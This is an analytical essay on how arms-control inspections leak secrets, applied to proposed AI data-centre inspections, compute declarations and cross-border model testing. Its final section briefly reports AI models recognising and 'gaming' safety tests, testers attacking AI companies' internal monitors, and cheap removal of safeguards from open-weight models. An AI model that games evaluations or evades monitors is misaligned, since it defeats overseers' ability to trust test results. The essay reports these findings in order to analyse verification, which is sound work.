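The inspecting side values the deal at 6 and an attack at 4 + 5p, because access that catches more cheating also reveals more targets. It will therefore keep the deal only if p is at most 0.4. The deal also requires p to be above 0.5, so no deal is possible.

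Suppose the negotiators then find a way to inspect that leaks less, so that an attack is worth only 4 + 2p. The inspecting side will now keep the deal at any p up to 1, and any p above 0.5 will satisfy both sides.

Negotiators could also change the payoffs instead of the inspections. If the host lost 20 by getting caught, it would comply whenever p was above one third, and a p between one third and 0.4 would work. If the deal were worth 7 to the inspecting side, that side would tolerate a p of up to 0.6. A dispute over cameras and access routes may therefore be easier to settle with bigger penalties or a more valuable treaty.

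### The bare cupboard

Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is probably Britain's behaviour between the world wars, because it comes from government papers not written for foreign readers. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, expected to hear about a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but that hardly mattered.

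Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a country with conscription had a large reserve of trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection could have helped. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, accepted that this had worked. France wanted inspections in any treaty on land or air forces.

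Britain resisted inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

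The British case shows that a government can sincerely refuse inspection for reasons other than cheating, but it doesn't fit the model neatly. In the model, the inspecting state uses what it learns to attack or out-arm the host. British officials were worried about France, which was not going to attack them. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The trade-off seems to include damage to a state's reputation among its friends as well as losses in war.

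### Iraq, the INF Treaty and the 40 percent

Coe and Vaynman follow Koblentz in arguing that Saddam was protecting himself. They add that if inspections had not endangered him, he would have accepted ones thorough enough to satisfy Washington, and Iraq and the United States would have avoided the 2003 war.

That goes too far, because their model depends on a reward for compliance, and Washington had already tied the end of sanctions to Saddam's removal. The American investigators they cite also found that he planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Inspectors would therefore have had to stay in Iraq permanently, and Washington would have had to accept Saddam remaining in power.

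The INF Treaty is their main example of a trade-off that became mild enough for a deal. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree in the early 1980s because inspections anywhere and at any time would have exposed too much, and succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections. But the newspaper article they cite for the earlier American demand appeared in March 1987, the same month Washington made that proposal, according to records published by the National Security Archive. This weakens the comparison, but not the evidence that American officials retreated from their proposal once they imagined Soviet inspectors in American factories.

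Coe and Vaynman also compare the failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 (the appendix says 1979). They attribute the different outcomes to the launch of American spy satellites. But the United States had been recovering satellite photographs since August 1960, so the launches alone cannot explain why the freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I later succeeded, though improvements in the satellites might.

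Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure is the total spending in rivalries where a severe trade-off "sometimes arose", so it includes money that the rivals would have spent even without the trade-off. They conclude more cautiously that the trade-off could explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms, which seems reasonable.

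### How well the theory holds up

They chose their three settings for their differences in period, weapons and type of state. That is a sensible way to test whether an idea applies in different settings, but the sample is not random, and the United States was a main participant in all three. It is hard to tell from these cases how often rivals without superpower archives or satellites have faced the same problem.

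Circular reasoning is also a risk. Nobody can measure F in a real negotiation, so a historian has to infer from officials' words how severe the trade-off was. The historian can easily find worried memos if the talks failed, or reassuring ones if they succeeded.

Private documents are better evidence of sincere fear than public complaints, but officials also argue for their own interests in private. If the Admiralty disliked disarmament for other reasons, it would have had a motive to stress the danger of inspection to the cabinet. States that propose inspections can be insincere too. According to the appendix, Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave it with the "moral high ground".

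Older studies of verification recognised the fear of espionage but treated domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is a problem largely because of the trade-off between transparency and security. If inspections were harmless, governments could agree to whatever level of inspection satisfied their most suspicious faction.

This is a good answer to hawks who want more certainty, but a weak one to those who want no treaty. For example, harmless inspections would not have won over the American hard-liners who had hoped the Soviets would reject the INF Treaty.

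The Soviet records in the appendix also give the domestic explanation more support than Coe and Vaynman allow. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected in the Politburo that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had mainly been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened Soviet leaders' careers, and conclude that the real military risk had been small, which would mean that for some years the secrecy protected generals more than the country.

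Vaynman has since given more attention to domestic motives. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) write that early Soviet leaders also feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the system. They add that political pressure for more transparency than a treaty needs can destroy the treaty. Observers have difficulty telling which motive is at work because "security" can mean the safety of the country, the regime or a general's job, and a government will usually use the same word for all three.

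### Technologies that are hard to separate

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to avoid circular reasoning by predicting the severity of the trade-off from the technology itself. They studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases.

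| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: deals with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right corner of this table a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had serious verification problems.

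Their most detailed case from the dead zone is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks in 1978–79 and returned to the subject twice in the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans could not work out how to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that verifying a comprehensive ban was impossible, and that inspections could disclose sensitive information about American satellites and create "an unacceptable risk".

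Civilian and military nuclear plants are just as hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but most states accept nuclear inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept them because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks, aircraft or ports. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military danger and saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

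Vaynman and Volpe also offer a different explanation of the missile freeze. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could easily tell them apart, because military missiles had moved into silos and space rockets had grown larger. On this view, these changes, more than better satellites, led to SALT I. Better satellites probably mattered too, since the United States still had to photograph the silos.

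Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and some of their classifications are debatable. Civilian industry uses chemicals widely, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as having few uses because only specialised military units handle the weapons. They also point out that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, gives technology less weight, arguing that new tools "do not independently help or hinder proliferation". Vaynman and Volpe, however, claim only that technology narrows states' choices.

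They are very pessimistic about arms control for AI. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and they expect states to refuse such inspections because the same algorithms will serve many other purposes. However, their study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these "enabling" technologies. Their forecast therefore extends the theory beyond the cases that support it. They also assume that inspectors would have to look at the software, whereas a limit on chips or very large training runs might require less access.

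One proposal is to restrict how states use capabilities that are too hard to verify. An observer can see the effects of an attack without inspecting the weapon, but only after the damage is done.

### Why better sensors can make agreement harder

Better monitoring technology can help, as satellites did, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that it can also do harm, because a sensor that is better at finding violations may also be better at finding other things. In the invented example, a new sensor might raise p from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to deter cheating. But if it also raised the value of an attack to 7, the inspecting side would no longer keep the deal.

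She looks at three effects of a new technology: how much a state can learn without the other state's permission, whether a state can demonstrate control over the information collected, and how much easier the technology makes it to hide things. She examines these effects for small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing.

A host is likely to care most about controlling information. With a tape measure, both sides see the same number and know what is being measured. A drone flying through a factory may record far more than its operators admit. If an AI system then analyses the recording, even an honest inspector might not know in advance what the system will find. The Soviets raised an early version of this worry when they objected to storing CargoScan's X-ray data on magnetic tape. A weaker sensor that the host can take apart and check may therefore be more useful for a treaty than a stronger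 one that it has to trust.

### Agreements in uncertain times

States sometimes sign a treaty after refusing for years, which technology and secrets can't easily explain if they change slowly. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman examines domestic politics as a cause of agreement rather than refusal. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a rival's politics are unstable, for example after a change of leader or a wave of unrest.

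Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat. A treaty has little chance of working, so it doesn't justify the drawbacks of inspections, including the secrets they reveal. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50 percent, a treaty may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive inspections in case the rival has not changed. Vaynman calls this "risking". Governments that already expect restraint from each other may respond to instability by "hedging", which means replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring.

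Her main example of risking is the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. On 10 September 1987, in Miami, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, and their main question was how much verification to demand.

Unlike the 2019 model, the argument allows for a change in how much the other side is willing to give up for access while the host's secrets stay the same. But leaders change far more often than rivals sign treaties. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985 without an INF agreement. Gorbachev made Soviet policy uncertain but also moved it in a particular direction, so it is hard to separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of Gorbachev himself.

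### Third-party inspectors

In principle, a neutral third party removes the trade-off, because it could go wherever it needed to and report only whether the host was complying. In the model, τo would rise while the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict stayed the same.

Both states would have to trust a third-party inspection body. Coe and Vaynman note that one state may fear that the body will be biased and keep quiet about cheating, while the other may fear that its enemy will penetrate the body and take its secrets anyway, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. Egel and Vaynman accordingly require that a third party be able to detect violations and keep secrets.

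These tests can conflict in a crisis. If a neutral body says only that the host has cheated, other governments will want to see the evidence before they impose sanctions or go to war, and that evidence may contain the information the host was promised would stay private. If the body refuses to show it, a government that already doubts the inspectors has little reason to act.

A less ambitious answer is to keep inspectors away from the places where they would learn most. Coe and Vaynman interpret the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way. The deal called for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that critics who wanted complete access were asking for a treaty that Iran could not safely sign. Inspectors who stay off the bases cannot rule out weapons work there, so the other side must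 decide whether monitoring the nuclear material is enough.

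## Site visits and compute declarations for AI data centres

No state appears to inspect another's AI data centres under an agreement. Some of the most detailed plans for such inspections come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its research still treats inspections as something governments might arrange one day, perhaps along the lines of START. Because no such visits appear to have taken place, any estimate of what they would leak has to come from the plans and from older inspections.

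### What inspectors would do

The simplest plan is to send inspectors to count the chips in a data centre, examine them for tampering and install cameras to show that none leave. MIRI thinks this could begin almost immediately.

Inspectors would learn little from a chip count alone, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a data centre with 100,000 of them running at 40 percent of their top speed could reach the limit in about seven hours. Inspectors who came once a month would probably miss such a run, so they would need near-constant information about what the chips were doing.

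*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, suggests "compute accounting". The operator would keep a record of every job its chips performed, and inspectors would check the record by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would also have to show that the unexplained chip hours were too few to hide a banned run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: features built into the chips that log their activity, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. Each layer, if complete, could detect violations without the others, so a violator would have to defeat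 all six. Inspectors might also scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the maker's design files to check for hidden functions.

The RAND paper predicts that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. The layers that depend on people need much less preparation. MIRI's researchers similarly suggest that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely most on sending foreign officials into buildings and having them meet staff in person, which is also how they would pick up the most collateral information.

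The draft treaty has the most specific rules. States would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

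Developers could still carry out training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, but they would first have to submit all their training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country when cheating is suspected. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. In a day, the host could stop a training run and delete files, but could not carry away 100,000 chips.

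Challenge inspections would need the unanimous approval of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Each of them could therefore veto inspections of its own territory, while other countries would have no veto. The veto would let either country stop its rival from using an inspection to spy on a military laboratory, but it would also let either country block an inspection that might expose cheating.

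### Who would see the results

The draft treaty would create a technical body to run the inspections and collect the declarations. This body would give the United States and China all information relevant to compliance that it received or produced, and it could not "filter or withhold information" from them. Both governments would use this information in their own verification, which would build on their intelligence services.

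This is the opposite of Hans Blix's rule in Iraq that intelligence should flow only towards the inspectors, but it has some advantages over what happened to UNSCOM. Neither government would need to hide an antenna in a camera relay to get the data, and neither could keep the full transcripts and give the inspectors only extracts. Both could also see the evidence behind any verdict, which a neutral inspector might have to withhold. MIRI's researchers admit that verification risks leaking sensitive information but think the danger from superintelligence justifies it.

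Other clauses promise confidentiality. For example, inspectors on challenge visits would give the executive council only information relevant to the treaty. But the council's first two members, the United States and China, have the most reason to spy on each other's AI industries, so these promises would mainly keep their secrets from third countries. A British or Indian data centre would be worse off than an American one, because its records would go to both Washington and Beijing, and its own government might receive nothing comparable in return.

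### Attackers, competitors and thieves

The harm from a leak would depend on who used the information. An attacker wants to disable a data centre, a competitor wants to build better models or chips, and a thief wants to copy the model weights. The table shows what each might get from the proposed measures if confidentiality failed.

| Measure | Attacker | Competitor | Thief of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
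| Chip register | Small or unmarked sites | Chip supply and cluster sizes | Sites worth breaking into |
| Visits and cameras | Guard routines, indoor power and cooling equipment | Layout of racks and network cables | Staff habits, and a chance to plant a device |
| Power sensors and network taps | Times when an outage would do most damage | Training schedules and efficiency | Data passing between chips |
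| Workload records | Military customers | Training methods and data | Code, and where operators store models |
| Chip design checks | Flaws to exploit | Chip designs | Flaws to exploit |

An attacker could find the largest sites without inspectors' help, but might learn from them which hall held the main training cluster, or that two supposedly separate power supplies ran through the same room. The inspection equipment could also create new weaknesses. The draft treaty allows for features that would let the executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The council could use such a switch only if Washington and Beijing both agreed, but a hacker who gained control of it could use it without their consent. The RAND paper recommends caution with verification tools that can also enforce a treaty.

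The register would be especially revealing about chip supply. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese list that included serial numbers could show which Nvidia chips smugglers had brought in, and perhaps which dealer had sold them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests data centre inspections could help show that nobody has diverted chips in breach of export controls. The United States would find that useful, but a Chinese company with smuggled chips would have a reason to oppose the register even if it never intended to break a limit on training.

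A register of Chinese chips would also show how many chips Huawei had made and installed. American officials could use that number to judge how well the export controls were working and where to tighten them.

Many organisations can rent computers in the same data centre, and a full record of jobs would show who used the chips and when, making military customers hard to hide. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks at sensitive facilities. But a state that asked for this treatment would reveal to its rival which data centres were sensitive.

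The draft would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present, and keep track of where those researchers worked. An intelligence service looking for recruits could easily work through a list of the most important researchers, since MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that probably only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models.

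The rules on code might expose training methods less than they appear to. Under the draft, the larger permitted runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so their code should contain few new ideas. The training data could still be valuable, as could the way engineers had arranged thousands of chips to work together.

The weights are the most serious problem because a thief needs only one copy. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but it would also have developers give the technical body checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on request, including the finished model. Each checkpoint handed over creates another place from which the weights could be stolen. One article would give Washington and Beijing everything relevant to compliance, while another would stop states from getting access to models they had not trained. Negotiators of a real treaty would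 have to decide which rule took priority.

Network taps carry a similar risk. While a model trains, its chips constantly exchange data that someone might use to reconstruct parts of the model. The tap would therefore have to check this traffic without letting anyone read it, and the RAND paper lists the analysis this requires as an unsolved problem.

Inspections would add less risk to model weights if spies could already steal them by other means. Belfield's September 2024 survey of AI institutions reported that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. If companies have improved their security since then, the added risk from inspections matters more, because spies have fewer easy alternatives.

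### What a training total reveals

A compute declaration could be as short as one number. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and these achieve 40 percent of their maximum. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

This is about 300 times the draft treaty's limit, so the example applies to a looser agreement that required states to report large runs without banning them.

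A rival could learn little about the model from the compute total alone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight in use for each fragment of text, so 3.1 × 10^26 operations could train a model with a trillion weights on 52 trillion fragments, or one with two trillion weights on 26 trillion. The rival would learn that the company had invested heavily in training, but not what the model could do.

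The number becomes more useful when the rival knows other parts of the calculation. If the rival knows that the run lasted 90 days and assumes utilisation of 35 to 45 percent, it can calculate that the company used 89,000 to 114,000 chips of this type. This could reveal a cluster the rival had not known about.

If the rival already knows the number of chips, it can work out the utilisation. This would interest a competitor because a company that runs its chips at 40 percent utilisation needs a quarter fewer of them for the same work than one at 30 percent. The calculation is much less informative when the chip count is uncertain. An estimate of 44,000 to 174,000 chips implies utilisation anywhere from 91 percent, which is implausibly high, down to 23 percent. A chip register would remove that uncertainty, so two declarations that seem fairly harmless separately would together reveal a measure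 of engineering skill.

A series of declarations would reveal more than a single one. Suppose the same 100,000 chips produce totals of 3.1, 3.1, 3.9 and 0.8 × 10^26 operations in four successive 90-day periods. Training would then have used 40, 40, 50 and 10 percent of the chips' capacity. The rise in the third period suggests that engineers found a way to keep the chips busier, and competitors would learn that such an improvement was possible. The drop in the fourth could mean that the model was finished and the chips had moved on to serving customers, that a run had failed, or that the government had taken over the machines. A rival with spies or intercepted messages might be able to tell which of these had happened.

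To enforce a compute limit, the other side needs to know only whether a run exceeded it. The exact total is mostly extra information, and cryptographic methods might eventually let a state prove that a run stayed within the limit without disclosing the total. Reporting less often or in broad bands would also reveal less, but either would make it easier to hide a run just over the limit.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

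How much a declaration would tell a rival depends on what the rival could find out anyway. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to try to find out what the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, contained. They work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

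The images showed nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably did not contain powerful AI chips, which give off a lot of heat. Four buildings in the other zones had many cooling towers. Cottier and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that those four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

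They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One picture showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, fans had coloured ghost images around them, which meant they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the organisation's running record of the site, dates these signs for each building and counts cars in front of one as evidence that it had opened. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were operating.

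Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips, which no satellite photographed, from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month gap between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

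Anyone can put these figures into the training calculation. At 40 percent utilisation, Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, with an interval of 1.1 to 4.4 × 10^26. These totals assume that the site did nothing but train, and the pictures do not show whether it did.

### How much a declaration adds

For a site like Horinger, a declaration would add almost nothing about location. It would replace the fourfold range with a chip count, which would help an analyst but probably not someone planning to bomb the site. The most valuable information in it would be about what happens indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies often rent computers under secret arrangements. A few satellite pictures a year also cannot show when training runs start and stop, but a power meter inside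 the fence could.

Outside estimates can be wrong, too. Epoch AI calculated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the site's size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

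Declaring a smaller site can reveal more, because foreign governments are less likely to know about it already. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. The draft treaty's register would include clusters of as few as 16. A cluster that size could fit in an ordinary office building, and a foreign government might first learn of it from the register. If it belonged to a weapons laboratory, its entry would reveal more than another entry for Horinger, the large data centre hub in Inner Mongolia.

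A national total would also be new information. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. All three researchers work for a firm that sells such data and has an interest in making the existing estimates look bad. Still, a complete register would show a country's total capacity, which outsiders have found very hard to estimate.

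Washington would probably learn more about China from a register with identical rules than Beijing would learn about the United States, because more is already public about American sites. American developers file permits for generators, water and construction, and local governments often put them online, sometimes with blueprints. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate sources for the power used by each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts. For Horinger, in China, it had a local announcement that one building was complete, but had to infer much more from pictures. The Soviet Union faced the same imbalance under the Open Skies proposal of 1955.

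Satellite images can also help check a declaration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found that they did not always match. An inspecting side could check official declarations the same way and send people only where the pictures raised doubts. Inspectors would then see less of most large sites, but the method would not work for a few racks of chips in an office.

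The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic information about location or computing capacity could leak other strategic secrets. That seems right for small and military sites, but location is a weak reason to refuse a declaration for very large commercial sites. A host would have a stronger objection if it cited the need to protect information about its customers, chip supply and training records.

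### Data centres as targets

The draft treaty gathers chips into fewer places partly so that other states could disable them, whereas most treaties that list sites help an attacker only as a side effect. MIRI's commentary notes that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and that the threat of losing them should deter cheating.

If a state had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the building. These would be last resorts in most cases, after measures such as sanctions and visa bans. Other members would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions.

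The executive council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so if the United States or China had carried out the attack, that country could apparently block a finding against itself.

The commentary's precedents would not reassure a nervous host. They include Stuxnet (the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges), the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox. Iraqi and Iranian officials have complained that inspectors helped their enemies choose targets. Under the draft, the states most able to attack a host's data centres would receive the list officially, so the host would not need to prove a leak.

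Russia and the United States could exchange lists of missile bases because each had submarines that would survive an attack. The draft prohibits hiding large clusters, so a state that obeyed it would have no hidden reserve of them. It would still have its armed forces, so losing every data centre would not leave it defenceless the way losing every missile might. China and the United States could each threaten to respond in kind to an attack on their data centres, but a smaller country with one large data centre and no long-range weapons could not.

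The threat might also make cheating more attractive. A government that feared an unjustified attack would have a reason to keep some chips off the register as insurance, even if it had no plans to train anything with them. An inspector would be unable to tell that reserve from preparation for a banned training run.

An AI treaty could borrow from the agreement between India and Pakistan and forbid attacks on any data centre that passed its inspections. The draft provides some of this protection by allowing attacks only when there is evidence of a violation, but the attacker would be the first to judge that evidence. Requiring an inspection before an attack would protect the host better, but it would also give a violator more time.

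### Keeping AI away from military bases

MIRI's earlier proposal to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites would keep inspectors from seeing some of the most obvious collateral information. For example, an inspector who drives through an air base to reach a server hall sees the aircraft on the way.

The proposal would be cheap to follow for new buildings, since companies already put many of their largest data centres on separate campuses. Under a related rule in the draft treaty, states should try not to house AI chips alongside unrelated computers. The commentary acknowledges that this might be inconvenient, because operators often house them together now. Without such a rule, inspectors would have more equipment to examine and more chances to see things unrelated to AI training.

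However, locating a civilian data centre far from military sites does not keep military work out of it. An army can use chips a thousand miles away over a network, and its jobs would then appear in the civilian data centre's records. To keep its jobs out of those records, the army would need its own chips at its own sites. Inspectors would then have to either visit those sites, which brings back the original problem, or leave them alone and accept that a banned run might happen there. MIRI's researchers expect that some military and intelligence data centres would be large enough to fall under the treaty.

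A treaty could allow each state to keep a small, fixed number of military chips without inspection. The number would have to be low enough that all of them together could not complete a banned training run in a useful time. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so 1,600 would take about a week. An allowance small enough to be safe under such a strict limit would probably be too small for a modern army, which would want the training limit raised or its own chips exempted.

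The threat of attack also makes it harder to keep data centres separate from military equipment. If a government believes that rivals might bomb its data centres, it will want air defences and soldiers near them. Inspectors who came to count chips would then see radars and missile launchers, even at a site built far from any base.

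## Testing another country's AI models

Counting the chips in a data centre shows how much training its owner could do, but somebody has to test the finished model to find out whether it can hack into a bank. In a cross-border evaluation, an institution in one country tests a model from another, with or without the developer's help. The most active testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began evaluating leading models in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

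Suppose two governments agreed that neither country's companies would release a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Inspectors would need only a yes or no for each model, but a tester might have to ask hundreds of questions to get it, and the replies would also show how good the model was at chemistry and how easily its safeguards could be bypassed. If the questions went through the developer's computers, the developer would learn which steps the tester's government considered hardest.

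### What each kind of access reveals

How much each side learns depends mainly on how the tester reaches the model.

| Access | What the tester can learn | What the host can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, some clues about training | Only what the tester publishes |
| Ordinary paid access | How the public service behaves, including its filters | The questions, and perhaps who asked them |
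| Access with safeguards off | The most the model can do | The questions, and which dangers worry the tester most |
| A closed model's weights, logs or staff | Training methods, past failures, security arrangements | The tester's methods for drawing out hidden abilities, and the skill of its experts |

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes downloading the weights of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and running them on CAISI's own cloud servers. The testers sent no questions to Z.ai's service, which kept the questions secret from the company, though the report does not say that this was the aim. A company can add filters to its service that are not part of the weights, and CAISI warns that tests of the service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

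A tester who pays for ordinary access checks the same product customers use, but the developer can keep all the test questions. The developer could train its next model on them, which would ruin the test, or recognise the tester's account and give it unusually careful answers.

Models can also recognise tests without the developer's help. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had almost never done this a few months earlier and were now close to American models in this respect. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Downloading the weights doesn't solve this, because the model is reacting to the question rather than to whoever asked it.

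Developers of closed models, whose weights stay secret, usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and put separate filters around it. To compare American models with GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. The public versions have the filters on, so the companies almost certainly had to agree to testing without them.

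Nobody needs permission to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The deepest access is to a closed model's weights, its activity logs or the people who built it. In July 2026, UK AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. A successful tester learns how to get past the monitor, which would also help a foreign spy, and the company learns what a government's experts try first.

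### Why weapons and hacking tests are hardest to share

Leaking an arithmetic test does no harm beyond making the test useless. But someone who reads a leaked question about making a pathogen more dangerous might learn which step matters, and might learn from the answer key how to do it.

CAISI says its private test of hacking requests has 30 questions, each with an openly malicious purpose, on subjects such as planning attacks and evading defences. For its private biology test, CAISI gives neither the number of questions nor their subjects. It says only that the test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct. But the graders look for particular keywords in each answer, and a list of those keywords would be a partial answer key.

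Methods of questioning can be sensitive too. Testers try to find the most a model can do, which they call elicitation, and a good technique makes the model more useful to everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions. CAISI found a smaller effect with GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt from Z.ai. Z.ai had made that prompt public, but a government that discovered a better one for weapons research would want to keep it secret.

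Bucknall and colleagues add that a good test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. A government testing whether AI could attack its power grid may also need to use detailed knowledge of the grid, which it would be very unlikely to show a rival.

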